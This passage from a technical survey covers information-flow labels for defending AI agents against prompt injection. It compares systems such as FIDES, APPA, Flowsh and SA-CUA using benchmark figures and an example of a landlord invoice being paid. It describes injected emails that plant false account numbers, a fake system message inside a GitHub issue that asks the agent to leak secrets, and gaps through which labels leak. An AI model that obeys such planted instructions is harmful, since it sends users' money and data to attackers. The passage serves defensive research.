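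SEAgent also clears its graph and the agent's context after each request, and keeps the user's messages and the tools' results in a separate store. If the graph lasted for a whole conversation, one web search could block an unrelated request made an hour later. Clearing only the graph would leave the search results in the context, where a hidden instruction could affect how the agent handles the user's next message. When a new request needs something from the store, a language model selects the relevant entries, and SEAgent restores their text to the context and their paths to the graph.

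This memory can make the agent less reliable. On the original API-Bank conversations, the unprotected agent got 74.4% of tool calls right in tasks with two tools, while SEAgent with its memory switched on got 50.0% right. Across all the tasks, the figures were 73.0% and 68.3%.

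## What happens if the agent's level falls with what it reads?

Under the low-water-mark rule, the assistant may open the inbox, but its level then falls to that of the emails. It can still tell the user what the emails contain, and it loses only the actions that need a higher level, such as paying the landlord. SEAgent gets a similar effect by tracking paths between tools, whereas the low-water-mark rule needs just one number for the whole context.

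### The taint-tracking loop

Costa and colleagues describe the rule as a loop in the program around the model. Programmers call this taint tracking, because low-integrity data taints whatever it may have influenced. Costa and colleagues use two levels, trusted and untrusted, but the loop works the same way with numbered levels. Each message has a label, and the program also keeps a label L for the whole history.

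1. When a message arrives from the user, a tool or the model, the program adds it to the history and sets L to the lower of L and the message's label.
2. If the message came from the user or a tool, the program sends the whole history to the model. The reply gets the label L, because any part of the history may have shaped it.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the choice of tool and each of its inputs have the reply's label. The gate allows a consequential action only if all of these labels are high enough. Otherwise the loop stops.
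4. If the gate allows the call, the program runs the tool. The result gets the lowest label among the call, its inputs and the data the tool read. Any data the tool changed gets the same label. The result then enters the history as a new message.
5. If the reply is an ordinary answer, the program shows it to the user and the loop ends.

Because of the fourth step, a result can have a lower level than the data it came from. Suppose the assistant reads the attacker's email and then looks up the user's saved payees, which have level 2. The result has level 0, because the attacker might have misled the assistant into looking up the wrong payee.

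In the landlord example, the labels change like this:

| Message added to the history | Its label | Level of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 3 | 3 |
| Request to pay the invoice | 2 | 2 |
| Call that searches the inbox | 2 | 2 |
| Search result with both emails | 0 | 0 |
| Call that makes the payment | 0 | 0 |

The gate allows the search because searching is not a consequential action. It blocks the payment, which requires level 2, because the call has level 0.

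Like SEAgent, the gate blocks the payment even if the assistant has chosen the landlord's account. LOMAC, an older system that applied the low-water-mark rule to Linux, had the same limitation. It could not distinguish a program that still worked properly after reading low-integrity data from one that an attacker had taken over, so it restricted both (Fraser 2001, *LOMAC*).

The loop even refuses some calls that a task requires whatever the emails say. For example, Costa and colleagues' task of forwarding three emails as a Slack message always takes the same two calls. The model makes the second call with the emails in its context, so the gate refuses it if sending a message counts as consequential. If the user asks for a payment to a known account and a summary of the inbox, the assistant can do both only if it makes the payment before it reads the inbox.

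### Self-revocation in LOMAC

LOMAC divided a computer into two levels. System programs and settings were high, while ordinary users' files and everything from the network were low. A high program fell to low as soon as it read a low file or received anything from the network. Any program it started afterwards also began at low.

This sometimes made programs fail partway through their work. Fraser's *LWM* (2000), a message to a mailing list for operating-system developers, gives an example from LOMAC's early prototypes. An administrator would type "ps auxw | less", which runs two programs. The first lists everything running on the computer and sends the list through a channel called a pipe to the second, which displays it a screen at a time. Both programs and the pipe started at high. The first program read low-integrity system information, fell to low, and could no longer write to the pipe,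 so the administrator saw an empty screen.

This is the self-revocation that Biba foresaw. Neither program had done anything wrong, and their programmers had no reason to expect the failure. According to *mac_lomac.4*, the manual page for FreeBSD's version of LOMAC, a program whose level falls may also lose access to files it has mapped into memory.

Fraser's first solution was to treat all the programs in such a chain as one subject, so that their levels fell together and they could keep exchanging data. This worked for commands that people typed but caused problems for some scheduled jobs. *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, instead stops a program from opening a low file if doing so would take away rights the program is using. The program gets an error when it tries to open the file, which it can usually handle better than a failed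 write later. An assistant with a payment to make would then be unable to open the inbox. It would fail before it left any work half done, but it still wouldn't pay the landlord.

LOMAC also exempted a short list of trusted programs. One of them, pump, changed the computer's network settings on instructions from a remote server. LOMAC was meant to stop remote parties from changing settings through local programs, so pump needed an exemption to work. An assistant that pays invoices received by email does a similar job. But Fraser acknowledges that LOMAC could not contain an exempt program running at the high level if an attacker took it over. Exempting the assistant would amount to applying the fixed-level rule, and a language model that reads arbitrary email is much easier to mislead than a small program that handles network settings.

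### Label creep in a long session

LOMAC caused ordinary users little trouble. Fraser once reinstalled it on a colleague's workstation and forgot to mention it, and the colleague, who used the machine only lightly, didn't notice for 11 days. Most people's programs and files started at the low level, and LOMAC mainly blocked changes that Linux would have blocked anyway. An agent's users are much more likely to notice, because they often want the agent to handle the payments, bookings and messages that the gate protects.

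An agent's session also lasts longer than most commands. The program that lists what is running finishes in a moment, and an administrator's next command can start at the high level again. An agent's context keeps everything, so if the assistant reads one email in the morning, the gate will block a payment in the afternoon. This happens even if the user types in the account number, because the new message has level 2 but the context stays at 0.

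*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that further reading cannot undo this, so an agent that responds to the refusal by gathering more information will still be refused.

With four levels, a context can fall at most three times, and with two levels only once. At the bottom level, an agent that has read one newsletter has the same label as one that has read fifty hostile emails.

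Low labels can also spread beyond the session, because any data a lowered agent changes gets the agent's level. Suppose the assistant adds a reminder to the user's calendar after reading email, and the gate allows this because it treats calendar entries as harmless. The next day, a new session starts by checking the calendar and falls to level 0. This gradual fall of everything to the lowest level is called label creep. An early secrecy rule had the same problem in reverse. It raised each file a person opened to the highest secrecy level that person was using, so a dictionary became secret once someone checked a spelling while writing a secret report.

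LOMAC avoided creep in files by never changing a file's level. As a result, every temporary file had to be low, and programs that depend on temporary files, such as the text editor Emacs, could not run at the high level. Agents constantly store notes, drafts and downloaded material, so fixed labels would be hard to choose for these files as well.

### Asking the user less often

When the gate refuses an action, the program can ask the user for approval instead of stopping. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that many agents already ask before every consequential action. Labels can show which of those requests are unnecessary, because an action needs no approval if the context's level has not fallen.

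They propose two measures based on v(τ), the number of tool calls in a run τ that break the label policy. The first, human-in-the-loop load, is the sum of v(τ) over all successfully completed tasks. The second, TCR@k, is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each. TCR@0 therefore measures how much an agent can do without help.

The table gives their results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025.

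| Agent | Total approvals | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with taint tracking | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which hides low-integrity text in variables | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, a version of FIDES that plans around the labels | about 17 | 59.1% |

The first two rows show the effect of the low-water-mark rule by itself. The agent completed the same share of tasks but needed about a third fewer approvals. This benefit can disappear when low-integrity text is everywhere. On WASP, a test with simulated Reddit and GitLab websites, the agent with plain taint tracking did no better than the one without labels, because the pages contained posts by other users. Reading them lowered the context's integrity level, and every consequential action after that needed approval.

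Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia to avoid unnecessary falls in level. It shows the model the current level of its context and the level each tool requires. Before reading hidden text, the model is meant to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the text, and list the actions it expects to take afterwards. It can then read the text and let the context's level fall, or ask the user to endorse the text so that the level stays the same.

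Whether to endorse an input or let the agent's level fall depends on what the agent has to do next. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item needs a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten actions, whereas endorsing the email takes only one approval. If the user only wants a summary, the agent can read the email and let its level fall without any approval.

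With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The user's tasks were to upvote or comment on a post, so the agent never had to read the hidden text.

These measures count approvals but don't reflect how hard each one is to get right. If an attacker adds an eleventh item to the to-do list and the user endorses the email without noticing, the agent may carry out all eleven. A user who approved each action separately would have another chance to notice the false one. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user stops every attack. They also leave failed tasks out of the load, although in most failed runs the agent kept attempting actions that broke the policy, and a real user would have had to deal with those requests too.

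### Ways around a refusal

Kravchenko and colleagues designed their system, APPA, to give the agent a way to continue when the gate refuses an action. APPA never raises a context's level once it has fallen, so much of its design concerns what happens before then.

Before each tool call, APPA predicts what level the context would have afterwards. If the level would fall, the agent must either explicitly accept this or find another way to do the read. APPA also uses the predicted level to decide whether to allow the call, which matters for tools that read and act in one step. Suppose a single tool could find an invoice in the inbox and pay it. The assistant would call it from level 2, so a gate that checked only the level before the call would allow the payment. APPA would predict level 0 and refuse. In case the prediction was wrong, APPA also checks the actual label of the tool's result before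 adding it to the context.

An agent can avoid lowering its own level by using a branch, a temporary copy of itself that starts with the same context and level. The copy reads the risky text, and only the copy's level falls. Before the copy starts, the agent fixes the form of the copy's answer, such as a yes or no, a number within limits, or a choice from a list. Free text is not allowed. In Kravchenko and colleagues' example, a support agent uses a branch to read a public bug report and gets back only a ticket number, a severity and the name of a component. The agent can then update an internal database.

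The restricted form keeps the attacker's instructions out of the main context, but it does not ensure that the answer is true. If the landlord assistant asks a branch for an account number, the attacker's number fits the form as well as the landlord's. Whoever sets up APPA has to decide whether to trust values returned this way. Unless they choose to trust them, the answer keeps its low label and lowers the main context's level when it arrives. A branch also cannot undo outside actions, such as an email the copy has sent.

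If the context's level has already fallen, APPA can request approval for the exact call, including the account and the amount. The approval may come from a person, a fixed rule or another model, each within limits set in advance. It applies once and leaves the context's level unchanged, so the next payment needs a new approval.

APPA also handles tools that nobody has labelled yet by keeping a partial label, which combines the lowest level known so far with a list of sources whose level is unknown. If the program treated these tools' results as trusted, an attacker could exploit the gap, but if it treated them as untrusted, the agent's level might fall after its first call. With a partial label, the agent can continue until it attempts an action that depends on the missing level. Registered code must then determine the level of each unknown source, up to a limit set in advance. If no registered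 code can do so, APPA refuses the action.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA partly on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios. In one, the user asks an agent to read a public forum thread about a software problem, post a reply, and then file an internal request for a change. An agent whose level fell after reading the thread might post the reply but be unable to file the request. With three models from 2026, APPA completed 88% to 90% of runs, and none of the attacks succeeded. With the protections off, agents completed about 90% of runs, and attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5%.

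They then removed parts of APPA in runs with one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna. Completion fell from 88.0% to 56.5% without branches, and to 35.0% when the agent could not carry out the remedies APPA suggests after a refusal. No attack succeeded in either case. The low-water-mark rule does not account for all of this loss, because Bench-Corp also tests secrecy rules and required sequences of steps. Kravchenko and colleagues designed the scenarios to exercise APPA's features, so other tasks might benefit less.

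On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks by other developers, APPA again stopped every attack but completed only 64.2% to 76.7% of runs. Unprotected agents completed 83% to 98%. Part of the difference came from the scoring, since three tasks required an exact phrase that APPA's otherwise correct answers often lacked.

### Labels on files and websites

A coding agent does much of its work by typing commands into a shell, the text interface to an operating system. A single command can open hundreds of files, contact several websites and start other programs, so the gate cannot determine from the command's text what the command will read or change. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) describe a shell that watches each command as it runs. They note that Flowsh resembles LOMAC, although LOMAC dealt only with integrity and Flowsh also tracks secrecy.

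Flowsh gives a command the lowest level among these sources:

- the agent's context
- any hidden text that the agent passes to the command
- every file the command opens
- every website it contacts

If a command downloads a script from an unknown website and runs it, everything the script writes gets a low label. Flowsh stores the label with the file, so the label survives a restart. When a command changes an existing file, the file gets the lower of its old label and the command's. A later session that opens the file falls to that level. Label creep can therefore continue across sessions, but an attacker can't use a file to carry instructions past the gate.

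Flowsh holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the command ends. If the policy allows all of them, Flowsh applies them. Otherwise it prompts the user to accept or reject them together, because applying only some could leave the files inconsistent. It has to check network requests before they are sent, since it cannot undo them afterward.

A low-level command is still useful under this policy. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it could write to the task's folder and to temporary files, but not to protected files such as scripts that run automatically. It could also contact a website if that site was allowed to receive all the data involved.

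Kim and colleagues ran Flowsh with a current model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 office tasks of their own and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. They compared it with an unrestricted shell and with a simpler system that tracked only the context's label and treated all shell output as untrusted and secret.

| Tasks and system | Approvals per completed task | Completed with an approver | Completed without one |
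|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, unrestricted | 6.7 | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| Office tasks, context label only | 1.8 | 60.8% | 35.3% |
| Office tasks, Flowsh | 1.2 | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench, unrestricted | 9.7 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, context label only | 9.4 | 67.8% | 21.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, Flowsh | 0.4 | 67.8% | 61.8% |

Without an approver, all 51 attacks on the unrestricted shell succeeded and all 40 on Flowsh failed. With an approver, Flowsh completed as many Terminal-Bench tasks as the simpler system and sent far fewer requests, because it could recognise when a command had touched only trusted files. Of its 86 failed runs there, 21 were unrelated to labels and happened because Flowsh shuts down background programs when a command ends.

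In the office tasks, low integrity did the most harm when a task also involved private data. Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. It completed all six of the untrusted runs that used only public data, and 6 of the 27 that also used private data. Most of the failures came when the agent tried to send information out or use a tool that needed approval.

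The low number of approvals on Terminal-Bench is partly due to generous labels. Kim and colleagues marked the task files and the main software package repositories as trusted, although anyone can publish to some package repositories. Flowsh also gives each website a single label, so it cannot distinguish a maintainer's GitHub page from a stranger's.

The tests used an ideal approver who refused every request influenced by an attack and approved all others. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Flowsh gives users fewer requests and more information about each one, but Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

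Flowsh's tracking is also coarse. It counts a file as read if a command opens it, even if the command never looks at the contents. It ignores the order of events within a command, so a low-integrity file opened at the end also lowers the level of the files that the command wrote at the start. An agent can avoid some of this by splitting its work into smaller commands, but each command takes 0.4 to 1 second in Flowsh, versus less than 0.1 seconds in the unrestricted shell.

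## Why is it hard to give a piece of text one level?

Flowsh can treat a package repository as trusted, and SEAgent can treat Wikipedia as trusted, only because somebody labeled those sources in advance. Every rule described so far depends on this first label, which a system attaches before any model processes the text. If the attacker's email arrived labeled level 2, the gate would allow the false payment under any of Biba's policies. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed under-specified how to assign first labels, and they expect many real deployments to fail at this step.

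### Origin, truth and authority

A single level has to represent who wrote a text, whether it is true, and whether an agent may follow the instructions in it.

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) point out in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that natural language serves as both data and executable instructions, so trusting a text means believing that it is correct and has not been improperly altered, and also that it contains nothing that could set off a harmful action. Their system, the f-secure LLM, deals only with the second kind of trust, because earlier research had already studied the first. A text that it labels trusted may therefore still be false.

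A source can deserve trust for facts but not for commands. The assistant should trust the landlord's email for the rent and the account number, but should not obey if the email also asks for copies of the user's bank statements. The user may order any payment but could misremember the rent. A single level cannot express either case. If the email were at level 2, the landlord could direct the assistant as freely as the user can, and if it were at level 0, the assistant could not use the account number to make the payment.

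Even when a user names a source in the request, the agent still has to work out how far to trust it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a test in which the user tells an agent to ask Mike Chen, an IT specialist, how to make Vim the default text editor, and then to follow his instructions. Mike's reply contains the correct command, but it first tells the agent to delete the last line of one of the user's files. An unprotected agent did both. The user had given Mike authority over one setting, but labeling his message "trusted" would have extended that authority to everything on the computer.

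A program usually cannot determine whether new text is true, so most systems label text by its origin. Costa and colleagues, for example, give an email low integrity if it comes from an untrusted sender. The f-secure LLM sets its cutoff at the level of the user's request. It treats the request and the system's own components as trusted, and everything from outside as untrusted by default. Users can make exceptions, such as for messages from co-workers. These exceptions are broad. The planner may read any trusted text when it chooses the next step, so a trusted co-worker's email could redirect the whole task.

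Even the origin can be unclear. In another of Seip and colleagues' tasks, the user asks an agent to send a sales report to a colleague, Lisa Wong, and the inbox contains messages from both her company address and an impostor's Gmail address. In a small trial of ten difficult tasks, two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, both from lookalike senders, and none succeeded against Claude Opus 5. A verified signature would expose an impostor, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, points out that authentication establishes origin, not safety or correctness. A genuine software manual, for example, can still contain a harmful command.

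### Text from several sources

Wu and colleagues describe a user who has one file of their own observations about patients and another of medical studies from an outside database. The user asks the agent to join the two and send the result to a doctor. Under the combination rule, the joined file gets the level of the outside material. This is the safe choice, since an instruction hidden in the studies would also be in the joined file. But the user's observations lose their original level, and the system cannot restore it unless it has recorded which lines came from which file.

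Keeping items separate avoids some of this loss. In Wu and colleagues' main example, the user wants the agent to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns two emails from co-workers and one from an attacker. If the system gave the whole search result one label, the planner would lose the two emails it needed. The f-secure LLM checks each email separately and passes only the co-workers' emails to the planner.

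Pasted text is harder to separate because it arrives as part of the user's message. Narisetty and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison's warning that if someone tricks a user into pasting hostile text, the labels are wrong from the start. Suppose the user copies the attacker's email into the chat and adds "please deal with this". The email now has level 2, just as a stranger's error message gets a maintainer's level on GitHub when the maintainer quotes it. A chat program could record which text the user pasted, but people also paste their own notes and drafts, so a low label for all pasted text would block many legitimate requests.

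Websites also combine sources. A shop's product page may contain the shop's returns policy, a seller's description and customers' reviews, all at the same address. A high level for the page would let a reviewer direct the agent, while a low level would stop the agent from relying on the returns policy.

### Whole results or single fields?

A tool result is a convenient unit to label, but it can be too large. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, describes an example GitHub issue that starts with a plausible bug report and ends with a fake system message telling the agent to read a file of secrets and post its contents. Both parts get the label "untrusted" because they arrive in the same tool result.

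Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a way to label individual fields. In one example, an agent's call to post a message in a Teams channel is untrusted as a whole, but the text of the message has its own label, "trusted". Any field without a label takes the label of the structure around it.

This precision takes work. To add a new set of tools to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to results, and write or choose a policy for the tool. GitHub added simpler labels to its own server for agents, with one label for each result.

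Fields also help only when they separate the sources. In the landlord's email, the mail server sets the time of arrival, so that field could have a higher level than the body. The account number is in the body, along with everything else the sender wrote. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the boundaries between tokens do not show which stretches of text should share a label. It suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between system, user and tool messages, or between texts from different web addresses. These are easy to find, but they do not always separate one author's text from another's.

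### Missing labels

Developers sometimes forget to label a tool. Microsoft's Agent Framework has an experimental security feature based on FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues designed. It labels each piece of content trusted or untrusted, and it looks for the label of a tool result in this order:

1. A label on the individual item, so that a tool returning ten emails can give each its own.
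2. A label for everything the tool returns, such as "untrusted" for a tool that fetches web pages.
3. The lowest label among the tool's inputs.

The third option suits a tool that only transforms its inputs, such as a summariser, but would be dangerous for one that fetches new data. If the user types a web address, that input is trusted, so the page at the address would inherit the trusted label. The documentation also gives a default label for results that have none of their own, but doesn't make clear how this fits with inheriting a label from the inputs.

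The second option has a different risk, because a label for the whole tool overrides the labels of its inputs. If a developer declared a translation tool trusted, its translation of the attacker's email would also be labelled trusted.

Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of how its framework treats unlabelled tool output by default. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which introduced the feature in May, states that the framework treats a tool as trusted if the developer forgets to label it, and asks developers whether a stricter default would suit them. Narisetty and colleagues criticise the "trusted" default in their survey. By June, however, Microsoft's documentation gave the default as "untrusted".

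The stricter default, which treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted, makes a forgotten label easier to notice. The framework blocks calls that it should allow, and the developer will probably investigate. If unlabelled output is trusted instead, an attacker's text gets through with no sign that anything is wrong. Even under the stricter default, the framework trusts unlabelled content that does not come from a tool, because it assumes the developer supplied it. A developer who inserts a customer's message directly into the context has to remember to label it.

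### Why a screen cannot have one level

Some agents operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. A screenshot of a forum shows the site's own buttons beside posts by strangers, with no fields to separate them. Seip and colleagues point out that the agent's actions are equally unclear. A click may land on the application's toolbar or on a link posted by an attacker, so the gate needs the level of the click's target as well as the level of the agent's context.

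The SA-CUA system gives each region of the screen its own label. It shows the planner a screenshot with the untrusted regions blacked out, and it blocks clicks and typing there. A quarantined model, which has no tools, can read the whole screen and extract values such as a date or a web address. SA-CUA must check these values against a trusted source before the planner can see them or use them in a consequential action.

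SA-CUA hides regions based on who can influence them. A region counts as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can affect what it displays. For example, the time on a forum post is user-generated because the author chose when to post, but the word "created" in front of it is not, because the site always displays the same word. Seip and colleagues chose this test because people and models can apply it consistently, whereas judging whether a region could carry an attack requires detailed knowledge of each site.

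To find the regions, SA-CUA uses the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that also supports screen readers for blind people. It always trusts the browser's address bar and an application's own menus. Inside a web page, it hides everything unless a rule marks it as trusted. A language model writes these rules in advance:

1. Given only the site's name and category, it describes who runs the site and where users can add content.
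2. It receives the page's accessibility tree with every piece of text replaced by its length, and proposes rules for what to trust. One rule might cover the navigation bar, for example.
3. It learns how many elements each rule covers and revises the rules.
4. It checks the rules against the actual text and drops any that cover something the operator did not write.

An attacker's text could influence the model only in the last step, where the model can remove trust but not add it. SA-CUA stores the finished rules for each type of page, so one set can serve every post in a forum. It also discards any rule that would reveal more than half of a page. If the same text appears in both a trusted and an untrusted region, SA-CUA hides both copies, because a site may repeat a user's words in its own interface.

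Some user-generated content stays visible because it is too limited to contain an instruction. SA-CUA has 24 patterns for such content, including prices, dates and ratings. Here SA-CUA treats authority and truth separately. A seller's price can be false even though it cannot contain an instruction to the planner.

### How well the screen labels work

Seip and colleagues tested the rules on 160 screens, on which they had labelled 20,744 elements by hand. SA-CUA hid all 6,467 elements that were untrusted and could contain free text. An earlier method, untrusted content masking, shows everything except the elements on a list. When a model had to work out that list, the method left at least 36.7% of the free text on web pages exposed.

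SA-CUA also hid much safe content. With GPT-5.6 Luna writing the rules, it hid 56.3% of the trusted elements on web pages, compared with 4.7% for the earlier method. Microsoft's two defaults involve a similar trade-off. A missing rule in SA-CUA may hide a button from the agent, whereas a gap in the earlier method's list may expose the planner to an attack.

The rules have to fit the type of page, so a single set for a whole website would have been unsafe. When the researchers applied rules from one page to others of the same type, no untrusted free text became visible, but 4.8% did when they used rules from a different type of page on the same site.

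They then compared three agents, each with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner. One had no protection. Another, CaMeL-CUA, planned the whole task without seeing the screen, which is close to giving the entire screen a low level.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, no protection | Completed, no protection | Completed, CaMeL-CUA | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 web tasks that do not depend on the attacker's text | 7.1% | 97.6% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
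| 65 tasks with harmful steps mixed into useful instructions | 38.5% | 98.5% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| 78 tasks where the attacker supplies a false value | 38.5% | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| 36 desktop tasks without attacks | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| 99 website tasks without attacks | – | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL-CUA or SA-CUA. SA-CUA completed far more tasks than CaMeL-CUA, so labelling regions separately preserved much of the agent's usefulness. When attackers supplied false values, SA-CUA also completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, because an agent that accepts a false value usually fails the user's task.

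The second row makes SA-CUA look slightly better than it is. Before starting a task, SA-CUA checks whether the request describes the needed values well enough to verify them later, and returns vague requests to the user. In the tests, the researchers replaced each vague request with a more specific one for SA-CUA, while the unprotected agent worked from the original.

SA-CUA's results also varied widely between applications. On the tasks with false values, it completed every Reddit task but only 36% of those in the email program Thunderbird, where it often struggled to verify the values it needed. One of the website tasks closely resembles the landlord's invoice. The user asks the agent to send $100 to a shop whose account number appears only in an untrusted part of the page. The unprotected agent made the payment, but SA-CUA could not, because it had no trusted source to check the number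 against.

Hiding text can also interfere with the agent's own work. SA-CUA trusts the terminal, the window for typed commands, until a command could have printed text that the user did not write. In one task, the agent installed software and ran a short program to check that it worked, but SA-CUA then hid the terminal, so the agent could not read the result. In successful runs, the planner used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times after allowing for the lower price of repeated text.

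These results depend on trust decisions the researchers made in advance. They assumed that attackers had not taken over any trusted site. Because some tasks would otherwise have been impossible, they also let SA-CUA check software project names on GitHub, even though anyone can publish a project there.

### When the application knows the source

Applications often record where their text came from, which may make these difficulties easier to handle. A mail program stores the sender's address, for example, and GitHub's filter already uses each author's role. Microsoft worked with GitHub to pass some of this information to agents. GitHub's server can now label content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted.

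Microsoft also suggests using descriptions that some tools already have. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers declare whether a tool deals with outside sources, as a web search does. A system could label everything from such a tool untrusted without further work by the developer.

This works well when the application keeps each person's text separate or controls who can write in a particular place. It works less well when people copy in text from outside. The simple labels also discard information the application has. Unlike GitHub's integrity filter, the server gives everything in a public project the same label, even comments from its maintainers.

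The task also determines whether a record of the source is enough. In some of Seip and colleagues' Thunderbird tasks, the user wants the agent to forward invoices from certain suppliers to a colleague in accounts. A trusted file lists the suppliers' addresses, so the agent can choose the right emails by sender alone. The sender would not be enough if the agent had to pay those invoices, because a supplier's real address does not show that the amount is correct.

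## Why do labels get lost inside the model?

Even if every text arrives with the right label, the program around the model still has to label what the model writes. In ordinary software, the code often shows which data went into a result. A language model reads its whole context at once, and its output contains no record of which parts influenced it.

### Attention with three tokens

Attention is the calculation that combines information from different tokens. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, it is the only step that moves information from one token's position to another, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sightline*. Each visible token i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the position where the model is about to write has a query q. These are lists of numbers, and d is the length of the query and of each key. The model scores every token, turns the scores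 into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

- Score: sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d
- Weight: aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)
- Result: a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Suppose the landlord assistant is about to write an account number and can attend to only three tokens, each with a single number as its value.

| Source of the token | Level | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
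| User's request | 2 | 2 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 |
| Landlord's email | 0 | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.490 |
| Attacker's email | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 5 | 0.450 |

The result is 1.605, and only this number goes on to the next step. Three tokens that each had the value 1.605 would have given the same result, so nobody can recover the sources from it. Every visible token gets some weight because the exponential of any score is positive, so the attacker's token affects the result. If its value were −5 instead of 5, the result would be 0.705.

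The attacker's text can also change how much the other texts count. Even if the user's message stays the same, raising the score of the attacker's text from 0 to 3 raises its weight to 0.665, lowers the weight of the user's token to 0.245, and changes the result to 3.75.

Real models repeat this calculation many times. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 36 layers, each with 32 of these calculations, called heads. From the second layer on, each head combines values that are already mixtures. Each token the model writes then joins the context, and later tokens draw on it. As a result, no output token has a single source. Even if the assistant copies the landlord's account number digit for digit, the user's request and the attacker's email both went into the calculation that led it to copy that number.

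An attention weight does not show whether the model used a token, either. Xu and colleagues prove that an attention head can give a token almost all its weight and pass on nothing from it, and that one head can cancel another. They also examined model calls in thousands of open-source projects and found that 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so assuming that an input influenced the output was correct in most cases.

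### The lowest-label rule

In a conventional program, the line "total = rent + fee" names its inputs. The total gets the lower of their two levels, and fifty hostile emails elsewhere in memory make no difference. *SPA* (2026) uses this property for agents that write out a plan as a small program before they act. In this section's numbering, a step s that uses the variables x₁ to xₙ has the level

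level(s) = min(pc, level(x₁), …, level(xₙ)).

Here pc, the program-counter label, is the level of whatever determined that the step would run, which accounts for implicit flows. A payment step that refers only to a saved payee and an amount the user typed can therefore stay at level 2, even while another variable holds the attacker's email.

A model call gives no list of the inputs it used. Suppose the program labels a reply higher than one of the texts in the context. That text may have determined the reply, in which case low-integrity information has moved up, and the gate may allow an action that an attacker chose. Because the program doesn't know which texts mattered, it can rule this out only by labeling the reply no higher than the lowest label in the context. That lowest label is the highest safe one, so it should be the default. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise concludes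 that, for now, a system can only assume that the output has all the labels of the inputs.

The agent's tool descriptions count as inputs too. Costa and colleagues include the descriptions' labels when they label a reply, so a description from an untrusted developer could lower the context's integrity level before the user has typed anything. They call this labeling rule sound but possibly over-conservative. It is the main cause of label creep, and several research groups have tried to replace it with a more exact one.

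### Running the model again with fewer inputs

One approach, from *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis* by Siddiqui and colleagues, is to generate the reply twice. As Costa and colleagues describe it, an analysis first identifies the messages that influenced the original reply. The model then writes a new reply from those messages alone. The new reply is about as useful as the original, and it can have a higher label because fewer messages went into it.

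Text missing from the second context cannot directly affect the second reply with any model, but it may have affected which messages the analysis kept. Suppose the user first writes "pay the rent to account A" and later writes "the landlord has changed banks, so use account B". If the attacker's email causes the analysis to drop the later message, the model reads only level 2 text and still pays the wrong account. The attacker has influenced the payment through an implicit flow. With n messages there are 2ⁿ possible selections, so the selection can carry up to n bits of the attacker's influence.

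The program can avoid this by fixing the selection before anyone analyses the hostile text, for example by always keeping exactly the messages at level 2 or above. It could then compare the two replies and use the second only if they agree. An attacker could still block the payment by making the replies disagree, but could not redirect it. This amounts to applying the strict rule to the second call, so it cannot help when the account number appears only in an email.

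### Measuring attention and sensitivity

Other methods leave the reply unchanged and estimate which inputs influenced it. RTBAS, an earlier defence for agents, screens inputs by the attention they receive, so that inputs that appear irrelevant need not pass on their labels. This can fail because attention can be high for a text that has no effect on the reply and low for one that determines it.

Xu and colleagues built a tool, Sightline, to learn the difference. It runs the model once over a recorded prompt and reply, and measures how much attention each head gave to each input while producing the reply. A simple statistical model, trained on calls where the correct answer is known, turns these measurements into a score for each input. Inputs that score below a threshold do not pass on their labels.

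The threshold comes from inputs known to have influenced a reply. If there are 999 of these, each from a different group of projects, and the tool may miss up to 1% of real influences, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new example from the same distribution has at most a 1% chance of scoring below it.

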